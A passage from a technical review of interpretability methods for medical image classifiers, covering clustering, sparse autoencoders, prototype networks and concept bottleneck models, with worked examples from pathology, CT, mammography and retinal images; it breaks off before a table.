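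To describe the rest, the researchers used a separate network that had been trained to tell similar from dissimilar everyday photographs, with no pathology slides in its training data. They computed embeddings for 100,000 tumour patches with this network and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places a chosen number of points, called centroids, among the embeddings and assigns each patch to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its patches and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers tried eight numbers of clusters between 10 and 500 and chose 200.

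Each case then had 200 new measurements, one for the percentage of its tumour patches in each cluster. Together, these explained 73% of the variance in the risk scores in the first group of cases and 80% in the second. Ten selected clusters explained 57% and 61%, respectively.

The patches in one cluster showed small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue) next to a substantial amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called this the tumour-adipose feature. When they ran the survival model on single patches, the average score was 2.76 in this cluster and 0.97 in the next-highest cluster. Patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading small vessels, an established sign of poor prognosis, averaged 1.03.

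The percentage of a patient's tumour patches in this cluster also predicted survival without the model's scores. Its five-year AUC was 0.661 in the first group and 0.682 in the second, close to the full model's 0.698 and 0.686.

A tumour that touches fat has often grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and doctors already use the depth of growth, known as the T category, to stage the cancer. The feature could therefore be just another measure of depth. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on T3 tumours alone, which have all grown to a similar depth, and the feature was still significantly associated with survival. They suggest several possible reasons for the association, including obesity, an active role for fat cells near the tumour, and a link with tumours that have irregular, infiltrating edges, but they did not test any of these. Another group of pathologists has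 independently described a similar feature, which they call SARIFA.

### What the unexplained remainder means

An R² of 0.80 means that the share of a tumour belonging to each cluster predicts the model's score fairly well. It does not mean that the clusters explain four-fifths of the model. The survival model did not use these clusters, which a different network produced. A cluster can predict the score because it tends to occur alongside whatever the model does use.

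The evidence for the tumour-adipose feature is stronger than this, because the model gave high scores to the patches themselves. Something in those patches raises the score, but it could be the fat, the small groups of tumour cells, the contact between them or a property that no one has named. To find out which, researchers would have to change one and keep the others fixed, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they shifted the colour of skin photographs.

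Pathologists described only the ten selected clusters, which account for 57 to 61% of the score rather than 73 to 80%. The other 190 clusters improve the prediction, but no one has published descriptions of them.

The remaining 20 to 27% must come mostly from patches that the similarity network represents as similar but the survival model scores differently. The survival model averages the patches' embeddings and then applies a linear final layer, so its score for a case is in effect the average of its scores for the patches. If every patch in a cluster had the same score, the cluster percentages would predict the case's score exactly. Scores vary even within the tumour-adipose cluster, where the middle half of the patches had scores from 1.66 to 3.74.

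The unexplained part of the score is a concern because the similarity network is most likely to miss patterns unlike anything in everyday photographs. This part is also larger than it sounds, since its correlation with the score is √(1 − R²), which is 0.45 for an R² of 0.80 and 0.52 for an R² of 0.73. Either a new biological sign or a shortcut, such as a difference in staining, could account for that correlation. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method missed some features and suggest that clusters from other networks might reveal more.

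The part that the clusters explain could also contain a shortcut. One of the ten clusters was associated with low risk scores, and pathologists described it as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour with tube-like structures. Low-grade tumours have a better prognosis, so the tissue may explain the low scores, but the model might also respond to the blur. In the more recent cases, this cluster's association with the score was no longer statistically significant.

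### Sparse autoencoders

K-means assigns each patch to exactly one cluster, even if the patch contains fat, tumour and immune cells and is slightly out of focus. A sparse autoencoder instead describes the patch as a combination of several features from a large learned dictionary.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a patch's embedding x, a list of 1,024 numbers from a general-purpose image network called DINOv3. An encoder turns it into 16,384 feature values:

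f = max(0, W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from these values:

x̂ = W₂ f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. The maximum sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Each column of W₂ is the direction in the embedding that belongs to one feature. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

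‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt embedding. The second charges a price for every active feature, and λ sets the price.

A small example shows how the penalty affects which features are used. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 times the third, which gives a penalty of 5λ. Both descriptions rebuild the embedding perfectly, but training favours the second because its penalty is smaller. If patches with embeddings in that direction are common, the dictionary gains a feature for them. The hope is that an expert will recognize what these patches have in common.

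The training needs no labels. For each feature, the expert gets a map of where it is active in every image and a list of the images where it is strongest. The map resembles a heat map but shows one feature instead of explaining a whole decision, so the expert can compare many images where that feature is active and work out which property they share.

Two common variants change the training. A "top-k" autoencoder keeps only the k largest values for each patch and sets the others to zero. A "Matryoshka" autoencoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from the first part of its dictionary as well as from the whole, which puts general features first and finer ones later.

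Beattie and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of everyday scenes in which people had outlined 151 kinds of object and background. For each kind, the researchers found the feature that matched it best and calculated its average precision, which is high only if the feature is active on most patches of that kind and few others. K-means averaged 0.031 over all kinds, and its best cluster for "person" was active on roads. A basic sparse autoencoder averaged 0.224, and one that combined both variants averaged 0.389.

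Clustering may still have been a reasonable choice for the cancer slides despite this result. The comparison used 16,384 clusters, so k-means may have divided people among dozens of small clusters, each covering only a fraction of them. A pathologist could still have described each cluster. The 16 patches that best represented a cluster belonged to the same kind slightly more often than the top 16 for a feature of the basic autoencoder (0.795 against 0.748).

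### Ranking features for an expert

No expert can study 16,384 features, so something has to choose which ones to look at first. Beattie and colleagues wanted features that distinguish two groups of images. They took the highest value that a feature reached anywhere in each image and calculated

selectivity = 2 |U / (n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images in the two groups. U is the number of pairs, with one image from each group, in which the feature is stronger in the image from the first group.

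Ten images of each of two butterflies give 100 pairs with one image of each butterfly. If the feature is stronger in the first butterfly in 95 of them, U is 95 and the selectivity is 2 × |0.95 − 0.5| = 0.9. If U is 5, the selectivity is also 0.9, because the feature separates the groups just as well but is stronger in the second butterfly. If U is 50, the selectivity is 0. The fraction U / (n₁n₂) is the AUC of a classifier that uses only this feature.

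High selectivity is weaker evidence when a program has searched a large dictionary of features. With ten images of each species, a feature unrelated to the species has a probability of about 0.0002 of reaching 0.9 or more, so about three out of 16,384 such features would reach it by chance. Using more images makes these chance matches much rarer. It doesn't help if the two species were photographed against different backgrounds, because a feature for the background would also rank highly, so the expert has to look at where the feature is active.

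The researchers first tested whether an autoencoder would find anatomy without labels for it. They trained one on 56,300 images of fish and compared its features with outlines of ten body parts in another 4,600 images. Seven of the ten parts had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3, and the mean over all ten was 0.543. The examples shown include features for the head, dorsal fin and eye. Parts that covered few patches were harder to find, which matters for discovery because a sign that specialists have overlooked may well be small or rare.

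They then tried the ranking on *Heliconius* butterflies. The species *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical where they live together, but biologists have found small differences between them over decades. The researchers trained autoencoders on about 24,800 butterfly images and ranked the features for three pairs of lookalike subspecies. A co-author who specialises in the wing patterns judged the top five features for each pair. Twelve of the 15, including the first for every pair, matched differences that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing.

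Those 12 features covered only three differences, one for each pair. In one pair, all five features were versions of the same black bar or striping on the hindwing. They came from several autoencoders, so the repetition is partly a sign that separate training runs found the same trait. But a biologist who worked through the top of the list would have learned about only one trait from those five features.

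Two of the other three features were too diffuse for the expert to interpret with confidence. The third marked a white patch on the upper forewing, where no difference between the two subspecies is well documented. It might be a new trait, but nobody has measured it. The search also turned up a labelling error. Of the images labelled *H. melpomene*, the one in which a particular feature was strongest actually showed *H. erato*.

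Beattie and colleagues state that these are rediscoveries and that finding unknown traits remains future work. They chose known traits so that the results could be checked against existing descriptions. But the test is easier than real discovery in one respect, because the expert knew which differences to expect and could match a vague highlight to one of them. The study also did not involve a classifier trained to distinguish the two species, so it shows that DINOv3's embeddings contain the traits but not that any particular classifier would use them.

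### Features in CT scans that reports leave out

*Glyph* applies sparse autoencoders on a much larger scale and comes closer to searching for unknown patterns. Its researchers, most of them at Stanford, used records of 41,628 patients who had an abdominal CT scan. Three networks produced embeddings of the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results. Autoencoders then found 4,285 features, of which 343 came from the images, 3,315 from the reports and 627 from the laboratory results.

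The researchers tested each feature against 141 diagnoses first recorded between one and four years after the scan. They fitted a logistic regression for each pair of feature and diagnosis and expressed the result as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis rise when the feature increases by one standard deviation. Because they tested 604,185 pairs, they required a p-value below 0.05 / 604,185, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. At the hospital where they had trained the autoencoders, 4,463 associations met this threshold, and 397 features had at least one. Only 8% of the features came from images, but they accounted for half of these associations.

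They then applied the same autoencoders, without retraining, to patients who had played no part in the search:

| Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 3,667 from the same hospital | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| 17,224 from a community hospital | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| 6,085 from the Mayo Clinic, in other states | 3,109 (images and reports only) | 54.7% |

The rate was probably highest at the community hospital because it had the most patients, which makes weak associations easier to confirm. Many of the associations were already known, such as a feature for a scarred liver predicting liver cancer and features for hardened arteries predicting heart disease. The researchers treat these as a check on the method, as Lang and colleagues did with the known signs of cataract.

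An association can replicate everywhere and still reflect only the tendency of people who are already sick to get sicker. The researchers therefore adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other features. At the original hospital, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained after adjustment. A feature for fluid in the abdomen, which accompanies many serious illnesses, had 68 associations before adjustment and 14 after.

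The p-values are also somewhat too small, because the analysis treated every scan as independent even though the 14,652 patients at the original hospital had 20,391 scans. The diagnoses came from billing codes, so some of the "later" diseases may already have been present when the scan was taken.

The researchers used a language model to name the features. For each image feature, the model read the written reports for 20 scans in which the feature was strong and 20 in which it was absent or nearly so, then wrote one sentence about what set the first group apart. The researchers then gave the model this sentence and 40 new reports in random order to sort into the two groups. A name passed if the model sorted at least 30 reports correctly, which would almost never happen by guessing.

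The 47.5% of image features that did not pass also predicted later disease, but the language model worked without the scans and could name only what radiologists had consistently written down.

One of the unnamed features was associated with later pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the scans where it was strongest, radiologists immediately recognized severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel, a sign that the reports had not recorded consistently. The association with infection is plausible, since earlier research had linked bowel obstruction to bacteria escaping from the gut. The feature was therefore closer to a visible sign that nobody had reason to record than to something no human had seen, which had at first seemed possible.

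The researchers have not explained another feature, I87, which they describe as an uncharacterised pattern of the liver and bile ducts. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. The network computes a single embedding for the whole scan, so there was no map of where the feature was active. To locate it, the researchers covered one small cube at a time in each of 15 scans and recorded how much the feature weakened. It weakened mainly when the cube was in the liver, the spleen, the veins that connect them or the first part of the small intestine.

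I87 was more common in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but it still predicted disease in the other patients. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned a sign that radiologists do not know. Such a broad association could also come from a mixture of several findings, or from a general effect of illness or treatment on the scan. Radiologists cannot endorse I87 as a sign until someone can describe what to look for.

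Images seem to contain information that reports leave out. A group of five image features for hardened arteries was still associated with later dementia after the researchers adjusted for the patients' other risk factors, while a similar group from the reports was not. But adding the best features to markers from the medical literature made no difference to predicting dementia (an AUC of 0.870 against 0.871). Adding features raised the average AUC across 21 diseases from 0.749 to 0.774, though those features included laboratory results as well as images.

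### Unstable, split and mixed features

The dictionary of features that an expert browses depends partly on chance during training. Beattie and colleagues cite research showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still correspond to something real, and its absence from a dictionary is no evidence that the image network lacks it.

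*Glyph* used the same dictionary at every site, so its replication rates show that a given feature predicts the same diseases elsewhere, but not that a second dictionary would contain the feature. K-means has a similar weakness, since its clusters depend on how many the user asks for and which patches it starts from. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this for their main finding by recomputing the clusters from a different set of cases, and people could identify the tumour-adipose feature about as well as before.

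A single trait can also split into several features, as the striping on the butterflies' hindwings did. The CT dictionary has at least three image features for hardened or calcified arteries in the abdomen, so the 397 features linked to later disease represent fewer than 397 separate findings. A related fault is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for calcified arteries might stay inactive whenever the calcification is in the aorta, because another feature already covers calcification there. An expert who had named the general feature correctly would then be puzzled by the exceptions.

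Using only a few broad features avoids some of this duplication. Murthy, Tsia and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong did this with MorphoGenie, a system for microscope images of single cells, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to Technology Networks' *AI Tool Reveals Hidden Cell Patterns*, it learns a small set of features without labels, covering a cell's size and shape, broad internal texture and fine local details. Combinations of these features distinguished major subtypes of lung cancer cells, revealed the effects of drugs and tracked cells as they prepared to divide. The article, a republished press release, gives no accuracy figures.

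A biologist can check a handful of building blocks far more thoroughly than thousands of features. But "fine local details" only names a category, so the biologist would still need to know which details differ, and how, to recognize a cancer cell by them.

Mixed features, which combine several findings, have the opposite problem. One image feature in *Glyph* combines hardened arteries with disease of the colon, and the language model could name some others only by listing several findings. The researchers could not tell whether the network itself merges these findings, the autoencoder failed to separate them, or they tend to occur in the same patients. The explanation matters to a radiologist because findings that occur together may be a genuine syndrome. If the autoencoder merged them, the combination is an artefact of the method, and only one of the findings may be responsible for the association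 with disease.

### When a name fits only the best examples

People usually name a feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest, because these show it most clearly. For each of their ten clusters, Wulczyn and colleagues gave pathologists the 15 patches nearest the centroid, each from a different patient. (The paper gives the number of pathologists as two in one place and three in another.) The pathologists worked independently and knew nothing else about the cluster, so they were less likely to describe what they hoped to see. This procedure does not show whether their descriptions fit the thousands of patches further from the centroid.

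When the researchers prepared material to teach people the tumour-adipose feature, they used 25 patches from the centre of the cluster and 25 chosen at random from the whole cluster. They warned that some of the random patches might not show the feature as the pathologists had described it.

The automatic naming in *Glyph* has the same limitation in a less obvious form. The language model named each feature from the top quarter of scans where the feature was active. The test of each name used new scans, but it also compared strong examples with scans where the feature was absent. Neither step included scans with weak or moderate values, although the odds ratios use the full range.

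Suppose a feature is active in 400 scans. The name "distended bowel" is right for 95% of the 100 scans where the feature is strongest and for 30% of the other 300. The name would pass the test easily, but it would be right for only 185 of the 400 scans, or 46%. If the feature predicts sepsis, the scans without distended bowel might account for much of the association. A radiologist who then looked for distended bowel in new patients could find that it predicts sepsis less well than the feature did, or not at all.

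The risk is greater because the language model is told that the patients share some characteristic and is asked to name it, so it will offer a name even for a feature that has no single meaning. The sorting test catches many of these failures, but it can't catch a name that describes something that often occurs with the true pattern. If patients with a certain change in the spleen usually have liver disease, "liver disease" may sort the reports correctly even though the feature responds to the spleen.

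A stricter test would draw images from the whole range of a feature's values and have experts who do not know those values score each image for the named property, much as people rated grooming in the mug-shot study. If the name is right, the experts' scores should rise with the feature's value. The test should also include near misses, such as patients with the same disease in whom the feature is inactive. *Glyph* proposes comparisons of this kind for future work.

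## Classifiers built to decide through examples or named concepts

An expert who names a feature after a classifier has been trained cannot be sure that the classifier uses it. Some researchers avoid this problem by building classifiers that can only decide through examples or named concepts, which an expert can inspect. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. A concept bottleneck model scores named concepts such as "bone spur" and computes its answer from those scores alone.

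### How a prototype network decides

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the prototype network on which most later ones build, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with an embedding in every cell. Each prototype is also an embedding, and ProtoPNet has ten for each species. It computes the squared distance d between a prototype and every cell, then keeps the highest similarity:

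similarity = max over cells of log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when a cell and a prototype are identical. The final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

Suppose a toy classifier judges the edge of a breast mass. Radiologists call a mass spiculated if thin lines radiate from it and circumscribed if its edge is clearly defined. The classifier has two prototypes for each class, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. ε is 0.0001.

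| Prototype | Smallest d | Similarity | Class supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiating lines, patient A | 0.01 | 4.6 | Spiculated |
| Radiating lines, patient B | 0.1 | 2.4 | Spiculated |
| Clear edge, patient C | 0.5 | 1.1 | Circumscribed |
| Clear edge, patient D | 1 | 0.7 | Circumscribed |

"Spiculated" gets 7.0 points and "circumscribed" gets 1.8, which the usual conversion turns into a 99% probability of "spiculated". In one published bird example, ProtoPNet recognised a red-bellied woodpecker partly because its head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing.

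Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each image has a part close to a prototype of its own class and far from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest embedding from a training image of the same class. An expert can therefore look at the image part behind each prototype without needing a generator to draw it. Finally, training adjusts the weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero.

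Chen and colleagues contrast this with finding the images that most strongly activate a filter in a trained network. Those images may look like prototypes, but the network never compares anything with them. *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider prototype networks interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the network learned.

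### How an expert corrects a concept

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as ŷ = f(g(x)), where the network g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction ŷ. For knee X-rays, they used ten concepts that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

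A simplified version might calculate severity as 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs, with each concept also graded from 0 to 3. If the model gives narrowing a 2 and spurs a 3, the severity is 2.2. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is an artefact can change the 3 to 0, and the severity falls to 1.0. Nothing else in the image can affect the result, because f receives only the concept scores.

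Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded grades. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, and the researchers say it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist and a model together do better than either alone.

They also added a layer to an ordinary network after training, to try to read the same concepts from its embeddings. The typical error in the concept grades was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model. Even an accurate reading would not have allowed the same correction, since there is no clear way to change one concept inside an ordinary network without changing the others.

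### Two medical systems

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, combined the two designs in a model for mammograms. Cynthia Rudin, who had argued for interpretable models over explained black boxes, is a co-author of this paper and of the one on ProtoPNet. Eleven prototypes produce scores for three types of edge: spiculated, indistinct and circumscribed. The model then predicts malignancy from these scores alone:

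malignancy score = 6 × spiculated − 10 × indistinct − 16 × circumscribed

A radiologist can compare the mass with the stored examples and disagree with the classifier about its edge. They can also question the formula, for instance by asking whether an indistinct edge should count against malignancy.

*Aligning Human Knowledge with Visual Concepts Towards Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes Explicd, a classifier that does not need doctors to label concepts. The researchers asked GPT-4, a language model, for the criteria used to diagnose each condition. For skin lesions, these were asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, texture and pattern. Each criterion has several possible descriptions, such as "smooth, well-defined margins". Explicd measures how closely the image matches each description and computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum of the matches.

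In most comparisons, these restrictions cost little or no accuracy:

| Task | Measure | Restricted model | Black box | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, VGG-19 network | Accuracy | 78.0% | 75.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Bird species, ResNet-152 network | Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% | Koh and colleagues |
| Knee osteoarthritis | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 | Koh and colleagues |
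| Edge of breast mass | AUC | 0.951 | 0.947 | Barnett and colleagues |
| Malignancy of breast mass | AUC | 0.84 | 0.87 | Barnett and colleagues |
| Skin lesions | Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.0% | Gao and colleagues |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | Accuracy | 58.5% | 57.3% | Gao and colleagues |

The mammography results come from fewer than 80 test images. Radiologists who estimated malignancy for the same masses had an AUC of 0.91, although they had more information than the model. Explicd's advantage may have little to do with its criteria, because it started from a network trained on biomedical images and text, while the black boxes started from networks trained on everyday photographs. LaBo, an older concept-based system, had the same biomedical starting point but did worse than the better black box on every task, scoring only 80.9% on skin lesions.

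### What a list of known concepts leaves out

A concept bottleneck model cannot show an expert a pattern that is missing from its list of concepts. For example, a model that grades knees by ten established signs cannot reveal a new one. Koh and colleagues recommend the design mainly for tasks that the field already defines by standard concepts, such as grading osteoarthritis, which doctors define partly by bone spurs.

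The restriction can also make a model rely less on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training each species always appeared in one type of place. They then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds and was less strongly associated with any one of them. The restriction would not help if the artefact were correlated with the concept itself, for example if hospitals X-rayed knees with bone spurs on a different machine.

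When a black box is more accurate than a concept model, an expert learns that it may be using something that is not on the list of concepts. Barnett and colleagues suggest that their black box might infer a patient's age from the density of normal breast tissue. The gap was only 0.03 and the confidence intervals overlap, so there may be nothing to explain. Predicting sex from retinal images is a better candidate. Yamashita and colleagues' formula, which predicts sex from 42 named measurements, works much like the second half of a concept model and is probably less accurate than the neural networks. The gap suggests that there is more to find, but it doesn't show what to look for.

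Developers can add a direct path from the image to the prediction, so that the model can use information outside its concepts. The expert can then no longer be sure that correcting a concept removes its influence on the prediction. If the radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0, the direct path may still carry information about the spur.

A prototype network can show a pattern that nobody has named. For example, a network trained to predict sex from retinal photographs might match an area beside the optic disc with stored areas from women's eyes. But an ophthalmologist could not tell from these pairs whether the network had matched the colour, the curve of a vessel or the outline of the disc. The relevant property may also lie partly outside the marked areas, as with Grad-CAM.

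*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to fill this gap by changing properties such as hue or texture and measuring how much the similarity changes. This method again relies on an explanation produced after training, and it can only test properties that somebody has thought of.

### Prototypes that show the wrong thing

Barnett and colleagues first applied the original ProtoPNet to mammograms. It was accurate on held-out images, but it relied on regions unrelated to the edge of the mass. They then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the edge in 30 images, and trained the model with a penalty on prototypes that responded elsewhere. On average, 94% of the area where a prototype responded most strongly now lay within the mass, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet. Only 41% lay on the part of the edge that the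 radiologist had marked, up from 24%.

The researchers also removed prototypes that did not correspond to medically relevant features, which reduced the AUC for classifying the type of edge by only 0.004. Experts cannot edit a black box this way because it has no list of parts to remove.

These remedies make the model less suitable for discovery. If the tissue around a mass contained a real sign of cancer that nobody had described, the penalty would train the network to ignore it. The percentages measure agreement with a radiologist, so they are evidence of plausibility, but they cannot show whether a region outside the marked edge was a shortcut or a sign the radiologist did not know about.

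*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, a 2025 follow-up, used images from Duke, where the model was developed, and from other sources. It reports that, on one public subset, the strongest responses lay entirely within the relevant area. The black box predicted malignancy perfectly on the same subset, so those images were probably too few or too easy to show a difference between the two models.

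Prototypes were also flawed in microscope images of breast tissue. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (2024) reports that ProtoPNet was about 85% accurate with one prototype per class, even though its malignant prototype showed medically irrelevant material. With two per class, three of the four prototypes were irrelevant. With ten per class, most were duplicates, leaving two distinct prototypes per class, and the malignant ones were still irrelevant.

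An expert could at least see that something was wrong, which the accuracy alone would not have shown. But a prototype of a real sign that the expert didn't know might have looked just as irrelevant.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model gives "bone spur present" a score of 0.92 for one patient and 0.84 for another. A radiologist reads both as "present" and agrees. If patients with severe arthritis tend to get higher scores, the final layer can use the difference to predict severity. That difference might equally reflect the size of the spur or the X-ray machine used.

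The risk depends on how developers train the model. Koh and colleagues' "joint" version trains both halves together by minimising

error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

With a small λ, training puts less weight on accurate concept scores and can distort them to improve the final prediction. With λ at 0.01 for the knee X-rays, replacing the model's concept scores with the radiologists' grades made its predictions slightly worse. The correct values should have helped if the final layer had used each score only as a measure of the concept it was named after. With λ at 1, the same replacement improved the predictions substantially.

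*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models trained on the same knee and bird data and concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to the real properties they were named after. According to the paper, the results depend heavily on λ.

Koh and colleagues' "independent" version addresses leakage by training the final layer on the recorded concept grades, so that layer never learns to use extra information hidden in the network's scores. It made somewhat larger errors than the joint version on knees (0.435 against 0.418) and was less accurate on birds (76.0% against 80.1%). Some of the joint version's advantage on birds may therefore come from leakage.

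Independent training does not help if the concept labels only restate the diagnosis. In the bird data, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a network can learn to recognise the species and then output that species' attributes, without using the wing in the image to predict its colour.

Explicd has the same weakness. Its training treats GPT-4's descriptions of melanoma as correct for every melanoma, so even a symmetrical melanoma counts as asymmetrical. When Explicd reports asymmetry, it may have measured the lesion's shape, or it may have recognised melanoma in some other way and given the matching description. Gao and colleagues present one skin lesion whose scores fit the expected signs of melanoma, but either process could produce those scores. Dermatologists could test which is happening by grading the symmetry of individual lesions without knowing the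 diagnosis, then checking whether Explicd's scores follow their grades among the melanomas alone.

### What people accept when they see prototypes

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 50 online workers for each experiment, most of them with little knowledge of machine learning. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a prediction without the species name and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. These are the shares of predictions they accepted:

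| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% |

Participants who saw ProtoPNet's prototypes accepted 73.2% of its correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. Their acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a prediction was correct by about 1.4, compared with about 1.1 for Grad-CAM.

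Prototypes did less well when participants had to choose the correct prediction from four. For images that the model had classified correctly, participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, against 25% for guessing. Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. Their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and not significantly with ProtoPNet's. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that parts ProtoPNet treats as similar need not be similar in meaning.

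*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the similarity ratings were vague and that participants did not follow the model's procedure, partly because they could not see its similarity values. Kim and colleagues had hidden these values and the weights after pilot studies, to keep the task manageable. The objection is fair where it concerns the complete explanation. But a similarity value does not show which property two patches share, and a full ProtoPNet explanation, with ten prototypes for each class, may be too complicated for most people to use.

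The participants were also not ornithologists, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal test would involve experts in the field. An ornithologist might notice that two matched wings belong to different species, but would have less of an advantage with a pattern that no specialist has described.

Specialists have begun to judge prototypes. Biologists surveyed for *CountXplain*, a 2025 prototype network that counts cells in microscope images, confirmed that its prototypes showed relevant patterns. This is evidence that the prototypes are plausible, but it does not show whether the biologists would have rejected prototypes of artefacts.

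Pathologists may also see examples that a classifier never used. *Adaptive example selection for prototype based explainable mitosis detection in digital pathology* (Banik, Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain the decisions of a separate network that finds dividing cells in tumour tissue. For each cell, the method selects a few real images that support the network's judgement and a few that contradict it, then uses the cell's similarity to these images to approximate the network's confidence. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of dividing cells it found, was 0.84 on a set of canine skin tumours. This score does not evaluate the examples.

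Banik and colleagues call these images prototypes, but the detector does not decide by comparing cells with them, so their faithfulness depends on how well the approximation fits the detector. *Adaptive Example Selection*, the 2025 preprint, adds that clinicians can choose the examples themselves. A pathologist could test the detector on difficult cases this way, but could also end up with examples that look convincing and fit its behaviour less well.

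## Whether experts can learn to see the feature

A biologist can agree that a prototype looks relevant but still be unable to find the same pattern in an unmarked image. Researchers can test recognition directly by teaching people the described feature, then measuring how well they do on new images without the classifier. They have run this test with specialists on identifying a person's sex from retinal images and on recognising the tumour-adipose feature in colorectal cancer.

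### From a network's pictures to 14 hypotheses

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues first trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes to predict a person's sex. Its AUC was 0.728 on new photographs from Vancouver General Hospital and 0.658 on a public collection from many hospitals. The same network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

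The researchers used two methods to form ideas about what the network had learned. Guided Grad-CAM heat maps showed where to look, marking mainly the optic disc and the blood vessels, and to some extent the fovea. Feature visualisation, which changes a photograph step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female", suggested what to look for there. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges and more contrast. In the "female" versions the disc faded.

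Delavari and colleagues concluded that vessels and discs might both be more prominent in men, and turned this into 14 measurable predictions. Four were that men's discs are larger, brighter and sharper-edged, with a darker surrounding ring. Six were about how much of the retina, or of one part of it, the vessels cover. One was that women have a wider vessel-free zone around the fovea. The last three were that men's vessels have more branches, more nodes (the points where branches meet or end) and a greater total length.

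The researchers acknowledge that this step depends on what they happened to notice. But they used the pictures only as a source of ideas, so a misleading heat map would at worst lead them to test a wrong hypothesis. This matters because Guided Grad-CAM had already failed a test of whether its maps depend on the trained network.

### Why the second set of photographs matters

The researchers first measured the 14 properties in 100 photographs that the network had never seen. The paper reports that nine of the properties differed significantly between men and women in the predicted direction.

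Some of those nine could easily have been luck. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a positive result when there is no real difference. For 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

With 14 tests at a 0.05 threshold, we would expect 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 false positives, so chance is unlikely to explain all nine, but the first set doesn't show which ones to discard. The tests were also not really independent, because an eye with more vessel branches has more nodes. If one of these measurements is misleading by chance, the other probably is too.

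Delavari and colleagues therefore tested the nine again on 400 other photographs. A property unrelated to sex has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of passing twice, and the chance that at least one of 14 such properties does so is about 3%. The researchers also corrected the second round for the number of tests. Five differences passed. The table gives the sizes of the differences in standard deviations:

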